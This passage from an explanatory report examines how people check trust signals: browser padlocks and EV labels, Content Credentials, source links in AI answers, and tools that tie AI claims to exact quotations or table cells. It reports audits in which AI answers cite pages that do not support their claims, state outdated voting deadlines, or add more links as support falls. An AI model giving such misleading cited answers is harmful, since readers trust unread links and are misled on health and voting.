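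Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether anyone used the company name. Because they worked at Google, they could run the experiment on people who were browsing as usual. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. If users relied on the name, some should have become more careful when it disappeared.

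| On sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 pages opened | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Offers to fill in a saved credit card that users accepted | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Pages on which users opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The name attracted clicks, but most of the people who clicked did nothing in the panel that opened. They may have been curious or hit the large label by accident. Visits to one of the 20 most visited EV sites fell from 18.6 to 14.3 per user when its name was hidden. The researchers could not adjust for how much people were browsing overall, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

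The sites in this experiment were genuine, and nothing else about them looked wrong, so the results apply to users who face a perfect copy that lacks only the name. A missing name might still help someone who is already suspicious, for example because of an odd address.

The same researchers also tested wrong labels. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, and for some of them the label gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. People were about as comfortable logging in whichever country they saw. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the country looked strange, and one person who noticed "MX" on the PayPal page decided it seemed legitimate.

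Drawing attention to the address did no better. Thompson and colleagues showed another 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The end of the address identifies its owner, so this page belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked which website it was, 85% answered Google and 13% answered correctly. Six new designs that emphasised the last part of the address made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Frames around banknote features had helped people slightly, but those participants could see a flaw once they looked at it, whereas looking at a web address does little for people who can't read one.

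In September 2019, Chrome moved the company name on EV certificates from the address bar to the site information panel. The argument for the change was that the name took up space, could mislead people and had almost no effect on what they did. Sectigo, which sells certificates, objected in its podcast *Why Do Browsers and Academic Research Say Different Things About EV SSL?* (2019) that sites with EV certificates are much less likely to be involved in phishing or to spread harmful software. Both sides could be right, because a certificate that costs money and requires a registered company may well deter criminals, but visitors can use it to judge a site only if they notice it. Software that scores websites for risk could use the information without visitors noticing it.

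### From marking safe pages to marking unsafe ones

The padlock lasted four years longer. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but by 2023 more than 95% of the pages Chrome opened on Windows used it. Because the padlock appeared on nearly every page, including nearly every phishing page, it did very little to help people tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. In September 2023 Chrome replaced it with an icon of two sliders, a common symbol for settings. Chromium Blog gives three reasons: the new icon doesn't suggest that a site is trustworthy, is more obviously clickable, and is already associated with controls.

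The survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues had found a risk in this change. Participants saw the online shop with the padlock, the sliders or no icon, and said whether they would probably go ahead with an order.

| Icon | Would continue, everyone | Would continue, those who mentioned the padlock or its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% |
| Sliders | 53% | 21% |
| None | 50% | 17% |

About a quarter of the survey respondents who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing, whereas none of the bank customers in 2007 had reacted. The survey had just asked respondents to judge the shop's security, so they were looking for clues, and they had seen padlocks on almost every site for years. Most still did not mention the missing padlock. Most of those who did were put off the shop, even though its connection was secure.

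The survey poorly predicted how people would use the new icon. In the survey, 40% of participants clicked on the sliders to learn more about the shop, compared with 50% for the padlock. When Chrome tested the sliders with real users, they opened the panel more often than before and, according to Chromium Blog, did not seem confused.

Chrome now focuses on warning users about the exceptions, sites without HTTPS. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that the browser would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) report that this became the default for all users in October 2026.

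People who see warnings too often learn to click through them, so the Chrome team tried to keep them rare. The browser doesn't repeat a warning for an insecure site that someone visits regularly, and it doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. In a trial, half of users saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three.

The new warning still concerns only the connection, so it would not appear on a fake bank's site that had a valid certificate. To address that problem, Thompson and colleagues recommended in 2019 that browsers warn people when an address looks suspiciously like that of a popular site. Such a warning could flag the two v's, which only one of Dhamija's 22 participants noticed.

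### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials apply the idea of a certificate to photographs, videos and other files. A credential is a signed record of where a file came from. It might list the camera that took a photo and the edits made since, or label the picture as AI-generated. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard. Websites and apps that support it can show a small "CR" mark that opens the record.

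The camera or program that makes the file creates the credential in three steps:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, called a hash. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different hash.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and statements about the file's origin.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to the signer's name.

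To see how signing works, suppose a signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and wants to sign the value 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3, which is 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the original value.

If someone retouches the photo, the value changes, perhaps to 5, and the old signature no longer matches. Making a new signature requires the secret 7. In this example a forger could find it by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys of this kind use numbers with more than 600 digits, which are far too hard to factor.

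Software does all of this in a fraction of a second. It also compares the file's hash with the one in the record and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. The reader has little to do beyond noticing the mark and reading the record.

### What an origin label leaves open

A valid credential proves that a particular signer vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file or the record since. The statements in the record are only as reliable as the signer, and even if they are all accurate, the picture can mislead. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene or of a picture on a screen, and someone can publish a genuine photo of a flood with a caption that gives the wrong year. Conversely, an AI-generated diagram of the heart may be correct in every detail.

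The padlock's history gives some reason to expect that people will take a mark certifying a picture's origin to mean that the picture is real, just as it was natural to take a padlock to mean that the website was secure. A label such as "Taken with a Nikon camera, cropped in Photoshop" may help because its meaning is narrower than that of a tick or a seal.

Missing credentials are a harder problem. Anyone can remove them by taking a screenshot, and some websites strip them from uploads. A forger who leaves them out can therefore blame the website, just as a fake bank site can blame maintenance for a missing picture. When an honest photo lacks credentials, a website will often be the real cause.

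Browsers solved this problem by marking the sites without HTTPS, which worked only because HTTPS had become nearly universal. Imagine 10,000 photos, of which 100 are deceptive and have no credentials. If 10% of the honest photos had credentials, a warning on every photo without them would flag 8,910 honest photos along with the 100 deceptive ones, so about one warning in 90 would be justified. If 99% of the honest photos had credentials, the warning would flag only 99 of them, and about half of the warnings would be justified. Nigerian medicine buyers are in the first situation, since most genuine packs that should have a scratch-off code don't have one.

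Labels that say "made with AI" look more like warnings, because they mark the pictures that call for caution. But they depend on the cooperation of whoever made the picture, since a person who wants to deceive can use a generator that adds no label, or remove the label. If AI labels become common, readers may also start to treat a picture without one as a real photograph. In the padlock survey, 6% of participants reasoned in a similar way, mentioning the absence of a warning as a reason for their judgement of the shop.

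A good test of these labels should measure separately whether people notice them and whether they understand them. To measure noticing, researchers could follow the Chrome experiment and hide the label from a random group of people during normal browsing. To measure understanding, they could put the same valid credential on photos with true and false captions. People who understood the label would trust the camera's record equally in both cases and still doubt the false captions. If the label made people more likely to believe both kinds of caption, it would create a false sense of security, as the padlock did.

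## Source links in AI answers

A source link is a citation in an AI answer that leads to a page or document. That page can provide evidence that a claim is true, whereas an origin label can only establish who vouches for a picture. But like the phone number on a Nigerian medicine pack, the link has the weakness of coming from the same source as the thing it is supposed to check. The system that wrote the claim also chose the link, though someone else usually wrote the page.

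Most answers that draw on a web search now have links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Every summary had at least one link, and the median was eight. Chatbots average one to eight links per answer, depending on the system, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026).

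Links are sometimes missing where they would be most useful. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. About 9% of the AI summaries had no links, rising to 18% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk.

### Five steps and what they cost

Suppose the person with the headache asks Google about paracetamol and gets a summary of the average length that Agnoli and colleagues found, 283 words, with eight links. To check one link, the reader has to do five things:

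| Step | What the reader does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the link | Spots a small icon or number beside the claim | 1 second |
| Open it | Clicks and waits for the page | 4 seconds |
| Find the passage | Skims or searches the page | 25 seconds |
| Judge support | Compares the passage with the claim | 10 seconds |
| Judge reliability | Works out who wrote the page, when, and whether to believe it | 20 seconds |

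These times are guesses, but their total of one minute is close to what one experiment measured. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult questions with two possible answers and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, sometimes with three links. Participants took 2.11 minutes per question when they opened at least one link, and 1.08 minutes when they had links but opened none. Some of this gap may be because slower, more careful people are more likely to click.

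At a minute per link, the reader would need eight minutes to check a summary that takes just over a minute to read. Some answers would take far longer to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted an average of 44 links in answers to English-language questions about mental-health medication, although a minority of ChatGPT answers had very long lists of links, which probably inflated the average.

Few readers need to check everything. Someone who only wants the maximum dose can open one link, and if it leads to the HSE's page, they can judge its reliability in almost no time. The page may also list exceptions that the summary left out, such as low body weight, which a pass-or-fail verdict could not show. Finding the relevant passage is harder to speed up because the time it takes depends partly on how the answer is worded. In tests reported in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge,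 Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), people took up to three times as long to check freely reworded sentences as to check quotations. This is one argument for designs that show readers the passage directly.

Checking a link has to be worth the time. If a reader's time is worth €18 an hour, a one-minute check costs 30 cents. If the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the check would certainly reveal the error, the check is worthwhile when the mistake would cost more than €6. A wrong dose can easily cost more than that, but a wrong running time for a film probably doesn't.

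### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 American adults who let an app track the pages they visited in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary, and an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

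The 1% is approximate because Pew didn't see the summaries that people saw. It repeated the searches in April, collected up to three links from each summary, and looked for those addresses among the pages people visited next. This method misses clicks on a fourth link or on one that Google had since replaced. It also overcounts, because Pew credited the summary with any click on a page that appeared both there and in the ordinary results. Even if the true figure were 3%, people would have left the links unopened in 97% of visits.

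Users can also check a summary against the ordinary search results, but they seem to use those results less when a summary appears. Pew's figures alone can't show that summaries cause this, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

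Smaller studies have recorded people doing set tasks. *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* (Goodwin) describes a usability study of 70 American searchers. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay, and varied how the chatbot displayed its sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate the answers.

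| Study | What people were doing | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Browsing as usual | Visits with a click on a link in the summary | 1% |
| Goodwin | Eight Google searches | People who clicked a link in a summary | 19% on phones, 7.4% on desktops |
| He and Liu | Researching an essay | Clicks per person in the whole session | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| Ding and colleagues | Asking their own questions | Answers with links where people moved the mouse over one | 9.8% |
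| Kim and colleagues | Answering difficult questions | Answers with links where people opened one | 26% |

The results measure different things, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Goodwin's percentages also correspond to only eight phone users and two desktop users. Still, people in Kim's experiment, who had to find the right answer to a hard question, opened links far more readily than people browsing at home, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

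Hovering the mouse over a link is a much weaker check than reading the page. In Ding's experiment, hovering revealed only the web address. When He and Liu displayed the title and an extract of each source in full, each person hovered over them about 25 times on average but clicked less than once. The layout with the fewest clicks showed a preview on hover, which some people may have found sufficient.

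Some readers never notice the links. Half of the people in Goodwin's study saw no more than the top 30% of a summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concluded that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations".

### What people say they do

Surveys give higher rates of link clicking than browsing records do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study by the polling firm Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In the study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in a response. The figure was 34% for Google's AI summaries and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

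These answers are consistent with Pew's 1%, because they describe what people expect to do, while Pew counted visits. Someone who clicks a link once a month may honestly say they would click. The survey is more useful for explaining why people don't click. Some found the answer sufficient, and others preferred to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. About a third felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source. But a familiar name is poor evidence here, because it doesn't show that the publisher's page supports the claim.

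Not clicking can also be sensible, since the question may be trivial or the reader may only want a reminder of something they half-know. Pew found that around two-thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, ended with the person staying on Google or leaving without clicking a result. Pew's click rate combines trivial lookups, such as an actor's age, with serious ones, such as a drug dose, so it can't show how often people skipped a check they should have made.

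### How often the page supports the claim

A link supports a claim if the cited passage states or implies it. According to Worledge and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that about three-quarters of the citations in several AI search systems were accurate, but only about half of the sentences that needed a citation had a correct one. More recent audits of systems that people used in 2025 and 2026 include *DeepTRACE* (2025) and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), in which Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested research reports.

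| Audit | What it tested | Share with support |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | AI search engines and research systems | 40–80%, depending on the system |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 commercial models | 39–77%, depending on the model |
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries for trending searches, spring 2026 | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries for health questions, September 2026 | about 57% |

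The last two audits tested the same product and got very different results. One reason is that more than a third of the summaries in Xu's study were about sport, where most claims are simple facts. Another is that Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it.

The size of the units matters too. Xu and colleagues split each summary into about 13 single facts, while Agnoli and colleagues had about seven longer statements per summary. If each fact independently has an 89% chance of being supported, a statement containing three facts has only about a 70% chance of being fully supported. This difference in size could explain part of the gap even if Google's links were equally good on both subjects.

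Both audits found errors that a reader could not have spotted from the answer alone. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's summary included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages. Google's summary about the Artemis II mission stated that the spacecraft would orbit the Moon, although a cited page explained that it would loop around without entering orbit. Of the claims in Xu's study, 7.0% had no support in the cited pages, and another 4.1% contradicted a page or had conflicting support.

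In Agnoli's study, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which leaves health readers no linked source to check them against.

### The easy steps pass more often than the hard ones

Onweller and colleagues separately scored whether a link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the stated facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48%. Someone who does only the quick part of the check, opening the link and seeing that the page is on the right topic, would accept about 94 in 100 of GPT-5.4's citations, and nearly half of those 94 would not support the stated facts.

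Chatbots now rarely invent links in ordinary answers, though early ones were notorious for it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* puts the rate at 1–2%. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a claim is right, because nearly all links work, including those attached to unsupported claims.

More links do not necessarily mean better support. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 per report, the share of citations whose sources supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. The longer search would probably impress readers who judge a report by how much research went into it.

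The support scores may be too harsh because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one with citation accuracy of 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. If links become more reliable, the prevalence effect may make the remaining errors harder to catch.

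### A supported claim can still be wrong

A page can support a claim and still be wrong, so the reader also has to judge its reliability. Evidence on the quality of cited pages is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in Google's summaries had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited for health questions did worse than ordinary results on four of six measures, such as whether a page names a qualified author. Google's summaries drew more on commercial health sites and less on hospitals and government bodies. The credibility score used by Xu and colleagues comes from ratings of news sites, so it may not be a good guide to medical pages.

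A cited page may also be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study in which a detector was able to read some of the cited pages and labelled about 16% of those as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but a reader who opens one of these pages may be checking one model's output against another's.

Old pages cause a different kind of error. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. An outdated page can fully support an outdated claim, so the reader has to check the page's date as well as the passage.

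Agnoli and colleagues compared support with accuracy, using marking schemes that doctors had written for each question. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest. Errors by the software that judged support may have hidden a weak connection, and comparing whole summaries can't show whether a particular unsupported statement was false. The result is still a reason not to treat support as a substitute for correctness.

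### Links that people trust without reading

If few people open links, it matters how unopened links affect them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI summaries to 4,927 American adults and asked them how accurate, complete and trustworthy the summaries were. Some participants saw the summaries with links, and others saw the same text without them. Links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as working ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, and people's ratings may not match how they would use an answer outside the study.

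Ding and colleagues got a less clear result. They report in their abstract that links increased trust even when picked at random from other people's questions. But in their detailed results, people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. When people had moved the mouse over a random link, they rated their trust in the answer at an average of 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no links. They could probably tell from the address that the link was irrelevant. People trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

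The links in Kim's experiment were real and relevant, and they helped. When answers had no explanation, participants accepted 78% of wrong answers without links and 68% with links. They also accepted more of the right answers with links. In the next table, which combines answers with and without explanations, a hit is rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm is rejecting a right one.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ calculated from these rates |
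|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |
| Links, none opened | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
| Links, at least one opened | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. People who opened links did best, but they chose to open them and may have been better at the task anyway.

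More worrying, people who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The linked pages generally contained accurate information, so many of them must have missed the relevant passage, misunderstood it or believed the chatbot instead. Their d′ was also far below the 2.2 for consumers sorting euro notes, though Kim's questions were designed to be hard.

A link may have two effects that together explain the results of these experiments. Its presence makes an answer look better researched, even if the linked page is poor, while the page's content helps only the people who read it. A bad link is therefore most likely to mislead when users have to read the page to find the fault. They can often spot an irrelevant page from its address, but not a page on the right topic that lacks the stated fact, which was a common failure in Onweller's audit.

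### Voting deadlines and the official page

Some answers are much easier to check than the five steps suggest. McQue's report for the American radio network NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of seven AI systems before the November midterm elections. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, an error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, about one in three answers from Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT were wrong or outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

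In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) counts 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers to election questions, or about ten per answer, so the answers did not lack links. A voter who opened all the links in one answer would need around ten minutes and might find that several of the pages disagreed.

In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter could check the deadline by looking up one date on the state's official election page. The voter hardly needs to judge the page's reliability, because the state enforces the deadline it publishes, so an authentic page is very likely to be correct. Authenticity gives less assurance for the HSE's page on paracetamol, because the HSE reports what dose is safe but doesn't determine it.

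The check is also worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than about €5 by being misled, if their time is worth 30 cents a minute and the answer has a 5.9% chance of being misleading. The main difficulty is making sure that the page is official, because a fake site can copy a real one and many people misread web addresses. A voter who finds a different date on the official page can use that date without working out why the chatbot was wrong.

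## AI answers built from exact quotations and traceable numbers

Someone who opens a source link still has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim. Software can check almost instantly whether a quotation matches a page letter for letter, or whether a figure matches a cell in a table. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is much harder to automate, so designers have mostly left that judgement to the reader.

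### Quotations that the model can't alter

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages it returns, and writes a short answer followed by a page title and a quotation. When asked where the ancestors of domestic goats came from, it answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats.

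A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. While GopherCite is writing a quotation, software rules out every piece that would not continue an exact passage from the page. An early version without this constraint copied its quotations perfectly only about 75% of the time. Because of the constraint, the reader doesn't need to open the page to check that the quoted words are there.

Showing a quotation beside the claim saves most of the 29 seconds it takes to open a link and find the passage, based on the rough times given earlier.

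Newer systems use the same idea. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system can word a sentence freely except inside square brackets, where it must copy exactly from its sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers by selecting passages from them.

Paid raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. For questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. When GopherCite declined to answer the one-third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

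GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and correctly quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such mistakes. If no page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, GopherCite has no quotation to support a true answer.

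### Quoting from memory

GopherCite copies from pages it has just retrieved. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to repeat Wikipedia passages they had memorised. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and scored each answer by the share of its 25-character runs that appear in Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. For one small model, the average score rose from 35% to 55%.

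One test question was which player had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Before training, the model named LeBron James, with four championships, and in the same sentence credited Bill Russell with five awards. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six awards, mostly in Wikipedia's words. Across the TruthfulQA questions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 47% to 52%.

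This check is weaker than GopherCite's because 25 characters is shorter than most sentences. The words "won the award a record six times" would match Wikipedia even if the answer put the wrong player's name before them. A match also shows only that the words appear somewhere in Wikipedia, so the reader has no particular page to open.

### Why most products reword their sources

Commercial products usually paraphrase their sources and cite them. In 2024, according to Worledge and colleagues, Perplexity and several other AI search tools cited whole pages, while a "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini pointed to particular sentences. But only 15% of the sentences in Gemini's answers had proper citations. Elicit, a tool that extracts data from research papers, now shows retrieved passages that closely match each answer.

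Quotations are easier to check than reworded sentences, because the reader only has to make sure that the quotation is not out of context. With a reworded sentence, the reader also has to check that the rewording is faithful. But people in the same study rated freely reworded answers as up to 200% more useful than extracts. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to reword, even if that makes its answers harder to check.

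### Figures that software copies from a table

Numbers are easier to check automatically than prose because a figure in a table usually has one value and a clear label. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SymGen that uses this. The model writes a placeholder, such as the name of the cell that holds the visiting team's score, and software replaces it with the cell's value. When the reader hovers over the number, the display names the cell and highlights it in the table. The model can also write a sum, for instance adding a team's points from the first two quarters of a basketball game to get its half-time score.

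A model that selects a table cell instead of typing the figure can't mistype it, but it can select the wrong cell. In one practice example from the researchers' experiment, a summary listed the basketball player Stephen Curry as scoring 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

Such errors were rare in the models' own summaries. The researchers checked the placeholders by hand and found that 99.5% of GPT-4's pointed to the right cell, even though each game had more than 600 cells. Matching numbers in the finished text to cells by value found the right cell less than half the time, because many cells hold the same value. At an error rate of 0.5%, a summary with 30 placeholders would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one wrong one, if the errors were independent. Because wrong cells would be rare, the prevalence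 effect could make readers more likely to miss them.

### A mark that only the display program can award

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model type the figures but has a separate program check them. Solatorio works at the World Bank, whose economic statistics serve as the example. The check has four steps:

1. A database returns each figure with a label, the country, the year and what it measures.
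2. The model writes its answer and attaches a label to each figure it uses.
3. A checking program looks up the label and compares the typed figure with the stored one.
4. If they match, the display puts a mark beside the figure. A figure that fails gets a warning, and a figure without a label gets no mark.

The designer chooses how close a match has to be. The program can require exact equality, allow rounding, treat "5K" as 5,000, or accept a close value if the sentence contains a word like "about". Strict rules cause false alarms. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model rounded the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 from 5.69201612823412% to 5.69%, and the program attached a warning because it was set to require exact equality.

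Solatorio proves that every marked figure in the design matches some figure in the database under the chosen rule, which is a form of soundness. The corresponding form of completeness is that a figure with the right label is always marked. Neither guarantee covers the words around the figure.

### A sentence with two figures

Suppose a county publishes burglary counts for two towns, and a resident asks a chatbot whether burglaries fell in Ashby last year.

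| Label | Town | Year | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A24 | Ashby | 2024 | 412 |
| A25 | Ashby | 2025 | 371 |
| B24 | Burley | 2024 | 298 |
| B25 | Burley | 2025 | 340 |

The chatbot receives the question and the table. It replies that burglaries in Ashby fell from 412 in 2024 to 371 in 2025, and labels the figures A24 and A25. The checking program finds 412 in row A24 and 371 in row A25. The resident sees the sentence with a mark beside each figure, and can hover over either one to see its town and year.

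The next table shows what the program would do with other replies.

| The chatbot's reply | Figures marked | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fell from 412 (A24) to 317 (A25) | Only 412 | The chatbot swapped two digits, and the program flags 317 |
| Fell from 412 (A24) to 340 (B25) | Both | 340 is the figure for Burley |
| Rose from 412 (A24) to 371 (A25) | Both | Burglaries fell |
| Fell from 412 (A24) to 371 (A25) because of new street lights | Both | The table gives no cause |
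| Fell from 412 to 371, with no labels | Neither | Nothing |

SymGen would prevent the swapped digits because software would fill in the figure. Neither system would prevent the next three errors. The resident can spot "rose" by reading the sentence and the figure for Burley by hovering over it, but hovering won't show whether the street lights made a difference.

Using a figure from the wrong row is the most worrying of these errors, because the sentence looks right and both marks are present. A designer could make the error easier to notice by printing "Burley, 2025" beside the figure instead of showing it only on hover. The program could also check that the row's town and year appear in the sentence. That would catch this error, but it would miss swapped figures in a sentence comparing the two towns.

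### Time saved and errors caught

Several experiments have tested whether such aids help people check faster and catch more errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, and another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students AI solutions to arithmetic and reading problems. For some students, colours linked facts in the solution to the same facts in the question.

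| Study | Aid | Average time without the aid | Average time with the aid | Effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Hovering shows the table cell | 2.50 minutes per summary | 1.98 minutes | No difference |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs instead of the article | 45.8 seconds per answer | 33.0 seconds | From about 74% to 81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Coloured links to the question | 62 seconds per solution | 47 seconds | From 72% to 55% |

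All three aids cut the time people took by between a fifth and just over a quarter, but they did not reliably help people catch errors. In the SymGen experiment, 60 people each judged four basketball summaries, two with the aid and two without. They felt slightly more confident with the aid but were no better at finding errors.

The percentages for Irons and colleagues are estimates based on overall accuracy and the share of answers people accepted. By the same calculation, false alarms (right answers judged wrong) rose from about 9% with the full article to 16% with the paragraphs, while d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, stayed at about 1.9 or 2.0. So the paragraphs seem to have made people quicker and a little more suspicious, but no more discerning. A third group, which saw an AI's explanation of the answer instead, was the fastest at 25 seconds but caught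 only about 40% of the wrong answers.

The coloured links did more harm. People who had them wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions (15.5% instead of 21.2%), but the rate at which they caught errors fell by more, and d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The links show only that a number in the solution came from the question, but some students probably took them as evidence that the model had used the number correctly. The model also placed the colours itself, and no separate program checked them.

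*Traceable Text* (2024) reports a more encouraging result from linking phrases in an AI summary to passages in the original. With the links, readers answered questions about the two texts faster and more accurately, particularly when the summary contained invented details. The links may have helped because the questions required readers to inspect the original. People who see a link as a reason not to read the source can't benefit in the same way.

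People seem willing to read evidence when it is short and close at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which each claim came with two passages that participants could reveal with a click. About 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants knew their task was to judge the answers, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 1% of visits in which Google users clicked a link in an AI summary.

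Showing more evidence can also make an answer harder to read. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested cards that matched each claim in an answer with evidence from research papers. Most participants liked the idea, but some found the screen cluttered, and one could read only "a line or two at a time".

### Evidence for what an AI agent did

A quotation does little to verify an answer that depends on a whole search. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. A quotation from the listing may give the correct rent, but it can't show that the agent searched the right city, applied the student filter and sorted by price.

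HANSEL reopens the pages that contained evidence, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, and highlights the evidence in red. This leaves users much less to read, because in 96 recorded tasks the agents visited about five pages on average and only about two contained evidence. If the agent searched the wrong city, the user can correct the city on the page and see the new results.

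In an experiment with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time they spent on tasks they completed correctly. That comparison can't show whether they caught more errors. A language model chooses which pages to show, and it missed about 14% of the pages that people had marked as evidence. A user who looks only at the chosen pages could therefore miss the page where the agent went wrong.

### What an exact match can't rule out

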